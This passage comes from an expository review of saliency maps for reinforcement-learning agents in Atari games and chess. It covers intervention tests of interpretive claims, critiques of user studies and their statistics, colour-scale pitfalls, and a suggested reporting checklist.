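Those three experiments took little work. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside its usual route. The agent went past without eating it. They also inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They ran several games, and the agent mostly died of suffocation, not in collisions.

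The percentages mainly reflect the habits of a few research groups. Seventeen of the 46 claims come from one paper, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018), and another eight come from Greydanus and colleagues. The survey also dates from 2019. Saulières, in a review of papers up to 2024, counts 32 works on saliency maps, but someone would have to repeat the survey of claims to find out whether practice has improved.

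The wording of the claims is part of the problem. The 2018 paper calls salient regions the agent's "gaze" and says that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when the saliency moves from the other cars to the display that counts them down. Calling these regions a gaze wrongly suggests that the agent didn't see the rest of the frame. A person who stares at the cars may miss the display, but a network receives every pixel of every frame.

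### Turning a claim into a test

Atrey and colleagues worried especially about claims that no experiment could refute. Their example is the claim that in Seaquest, a game where the player rescues divers and shoots enemies, a diver "is noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy" and shot at. Nobody can observe a misunderstanding, and a video of the agent shooting at a diver would fit several other explanations.

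In their fixed form, the claim might read, "Divers are salient, so the agent has learned a representation that doesn't separate divers from enemies, which makes it shoot at divers." To test this, a researcher could save a game state with an enemy in front of the submarine, make one copy with a diver in the enemy's place and another with empty water there, and run each version many times.

| In front of the submarine | If the agent confuses divers with enemies | If it shoots only at enemies | If it shoots all the time |
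|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Often fires | Often fires | Often fires |
| Diver | Often fires | Rarely fires | Often fires |
| Nothing | Rarely fires | Rarely fires | Often fires |

If the agent fired in 80% of runs with an enemy, 78% with a diver and 75% with nothing, the shots at divers would not be evidence that it confuses divers with enemies. Even the pattern in the second column wouldn't prove that it confuses them, because an agent that can tell them apart may still shoot at both if shooting divers carries no penalty. The researcher should also record where the submarine goes, because an agent that steers away from enemies but towards divers must be able to tell them apart.

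### Spotting the overfit agent

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their saliency maps helped non-experts. They showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one trained with useful hint pixels and a control trained with random ones. The students watched the plain videos first and then the same videos with saliency maps. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Shown to the students | Chose the control agent | Chose the overfit agent | Couldn't tell |
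|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The number of students with the right answer rose from 11 to 18. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% said the overfit agent mainly used the ball, and afterwards 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels. This looks like a gain in accuracy and not just a greater willingness to answer, because the share who couldn't tell stayed the same.

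No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may account for some of the change. Greydanus and colleagues also don't report how many students switched in each direction. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.016 if seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, but 0.09 if ten switched to it and three switched away. Even with the cue highlighted on the screen, 13 of the 31 students didn't choose the control agent.

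### Chess players with good and bad maps

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players (rated 1600 to 2000). Each puzzle came with either no map or a map made by one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blur-style score (Greydanus) | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object masking (Iyer) | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

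SARFA maps helped, but the other two kinds did considerable harm. Puri and colleagues write that the object-masking maps were marginally better than no map, but their table contradicts this. They also claim that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut the time by 31% compared with existing methods, but neither figure matches the table.

The paper reports no significance test. If the 600 attempts were divided equally, each condition had 150, and SARFA's gain over no map is about 2.9 standard errors. That is fairly strong evidence, though attempts by the same player aren't independent.

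It is less clear whether the players learned anything about the chess program. Each map explained the program's chosen move, which is normally the puzzle's solution, so a map that highlighted the pieces involved gave players a hint. A study could test whether people understand the program by asking them to predict its move in positions where it plays a bad one.

The harm done by the blur-style maps may be the more important result. Players who saw them answered faster but less accurately than players without a map, which suggests that they trusted the maps too much.

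### Predicting what the agent will do

Predicting an agent's next action is a good test of whether people understand it. Iyer and colleagues found in 2018 that people could match object saliency maps to the right game scenes fairly well, scoring 0.81 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect matching scores 1. But when people had to predict what the agent would do, the maps helped no more than plain screenshots.

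*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study with 124 students who had no background in computer science. In a simple strategy game, an agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group of students saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The reward bars split the agent's predicted reward for each action into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to its own side. The students predicted each attack, then saw what the agent did along with any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions.

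Students who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than students who saw neither (p = 0.005), but this doesn't show that the maps contributed. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, and found a significant difference (p = 0.012). The difference in the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

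They also suggest that the maps helped people notice how the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, because 10 of the 15 students who mentioned this had seen maps. But about half of all the students had seen maps, so at least 10 of the 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence for reward bars is better. All eight students who noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies had seen the bars.

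No group got better at predicting over the session. At three decision points, the students with both displays did worst and those with neither did best. The students with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Anderson and colleagues told the students that a map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which may have affected how people used the maps. The maps actually measured how much the predicted reward changed when someone altered an object, and the study would be worth repeating with that description.

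*How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) analyses these predictions alongside those from a game with 144 possible actions. Random guesses in that game would be right only 0.7% of the time, so the percentages of correct predictions in the two games can't be compared without accounting for chance.

### Maps added to summaries of behaviour

Viewers may need to see how an agent behaves in general as well as maps of its single decisions. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested the two together in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. An algorithm made a short summary of an agent's games by picking important and varied moments, and the researchers added saliency maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers measured how well participants understood the agents, whether participants could identify the better one, and how satisfied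 they were with the explanations.

The choice of moments strongly affected people's understanding, but the maps were less successful. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cites the study as evidence that saliency maps don't explain single decisions well, and combines the summaries with reward bars instead.

Viewers' satisfaction and confidence are poor measures of their accuracy. The studies by Greydanus, Puri and Anderson report no confidence ratings, so they can't show whether people became more certain than their accuracy justified. Future studies could ask participants for the probability that each answer is right, then average the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Someone who is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has an average squared error of 0.24.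 If maps raise the stated probability to 90% without improving accuracy, the error rises to 0.33.

All of these studies are from before 2025 and used fairly simple games, so their results may not apply to robots or agents built on language models.

### Striking frames and colour scales

Anyone who watches enough saliency video will find frames that seem to explain what the agent is doing. Suppose the saliency map highlights the score display at random in 1% of frames, and an enemy is near the player in a quarter of them. A game of 2,000 frames will contain about five in which both happen. Screenshots of those five frames would look like a pattern, even though the map is just as likely to highlight the display when no enemy is near.

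Atrey and colleagues also chose their three hypotheses by watching games and noting "atypical, interesting or popular behaviors". That is a reasonable way to choose what to test, but the three results can't be used to estimate what share of all such claims would fail. A researcher who finds a pattern in one set of games should count how often it occurs in a new set, including the frames that don't fit. Printing random frames next to the striking ones would also let readers judge how typical the pattern is.

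The colour scale can also create a pattern. Suppose the ball scores 4 and the paddle 2 in one Pong frame, and the ball scores 0.04 and the paddle 0.02 in the next. If the researcher scales each frame to its own maximum, the two maps look identical, although the effect in the second frame is a hundred times smaller.

Anderson and colleagues divided each kind of map by its highest value over 16,855 games, which made brightness comparable between decisions but not between kinds of map. Because each kind had its own maximum, a bright map for health and a bright map for tanks could stand for very different changes in predicted reward. A single extreme value can also make everything else look dark. Printing the score that full brightness represents would help with both problems.

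Researchers could measure how much the way a saliency map is drawn affects readers by copying the design of *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), which assigned 90 people to three styles of map and had each person judge 60 maps.

### Tidy maps and good agents

An agent with a tidy map does not necessarily play well. In *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared maps from several networks on random frames from Pong and Space Invaders. They call these attention maps, but the maps are saliency maps because they were made with Grad-CAM.

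| Network | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Their description of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced TIT (their own) | 20.75 | 1,645 | Mostly on the objects, stable between similar frames |
| NatureCNN | 21.00 | 1,455 | Organised but less precise, less stable |
| Catformer | 19.98 | 1,427 | Disorganised |
| Vanilla TIT (their simpler version) | 9.60 | 752 | Disorganised |

Mao and colleagues suggest that tidy, stable maps may explain their best network's performance, but they concede in an appendix that the maps don't necessarily correlate with performance. Catformer played Pong almost perfectly and Vanilla TIT played badly, though both had disorganised maps.

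One possible reason is that transformers mix information between positions, so an agent can track the ball well even if its map highlights other areas. Viewers can also make the opposite mistake and trust an agent because its map looks sensible, as with the Pong agents that turned out to depend on the opponent's paddle.

People can make the same mistake when they choose a saliency method. Beylier and colleagues write that their choice of layer-wise relevance propagation is validated by its maps, which are less noisy and put more relevance on the objects. But if an agent uses the background, as the Sonic agents probably did, a method that puts little saliency there is wrong. Beylier and colleagues' recolouring test is a much better argument for layer-wise relevance propagation.

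### What a report should state

Readers can only judge a map if they know how its makers produced it. Settings alone can make a large difference. In the benchmark by Huber and colleagues, LIME's insertion score was 4.35 with settings that took 10.7 seconds per map and 2.55 with settings that took 1.7 seconds. Readers also need to know the number of training runs, because a map of one network can't support a claim about every agent trained the same way.

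The table gives an invented example of what a report on Pong agents could include.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Choice of frames | 20 random frames from ten games, chosen before drawing any maps |
| Output explained | The chosen action's logit minus the runner-up's |
| Method and settings | Local blurring with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, at every fifth pixel |
| Colour scale | The same for all frames, with the score at full brightness printed beside it |
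| Training runs | Ten agents from different random starts; the opponent's paddle was bright for eight |
| Checks | The maps changed with random weights and beat random and edge-detector rankings with two different fills |
| Interventions | 100 games per agent with the opponent's paddle hidden and 100 with the score display hidden, with all scores reported |

The last row should include interventions that counted against the interpretation. If the researchers ran no interventions, they can write that the chosen action is sensitive to the highlighted pixels in these frames, but they should not say what the agent "watches", "knows" or "wants".
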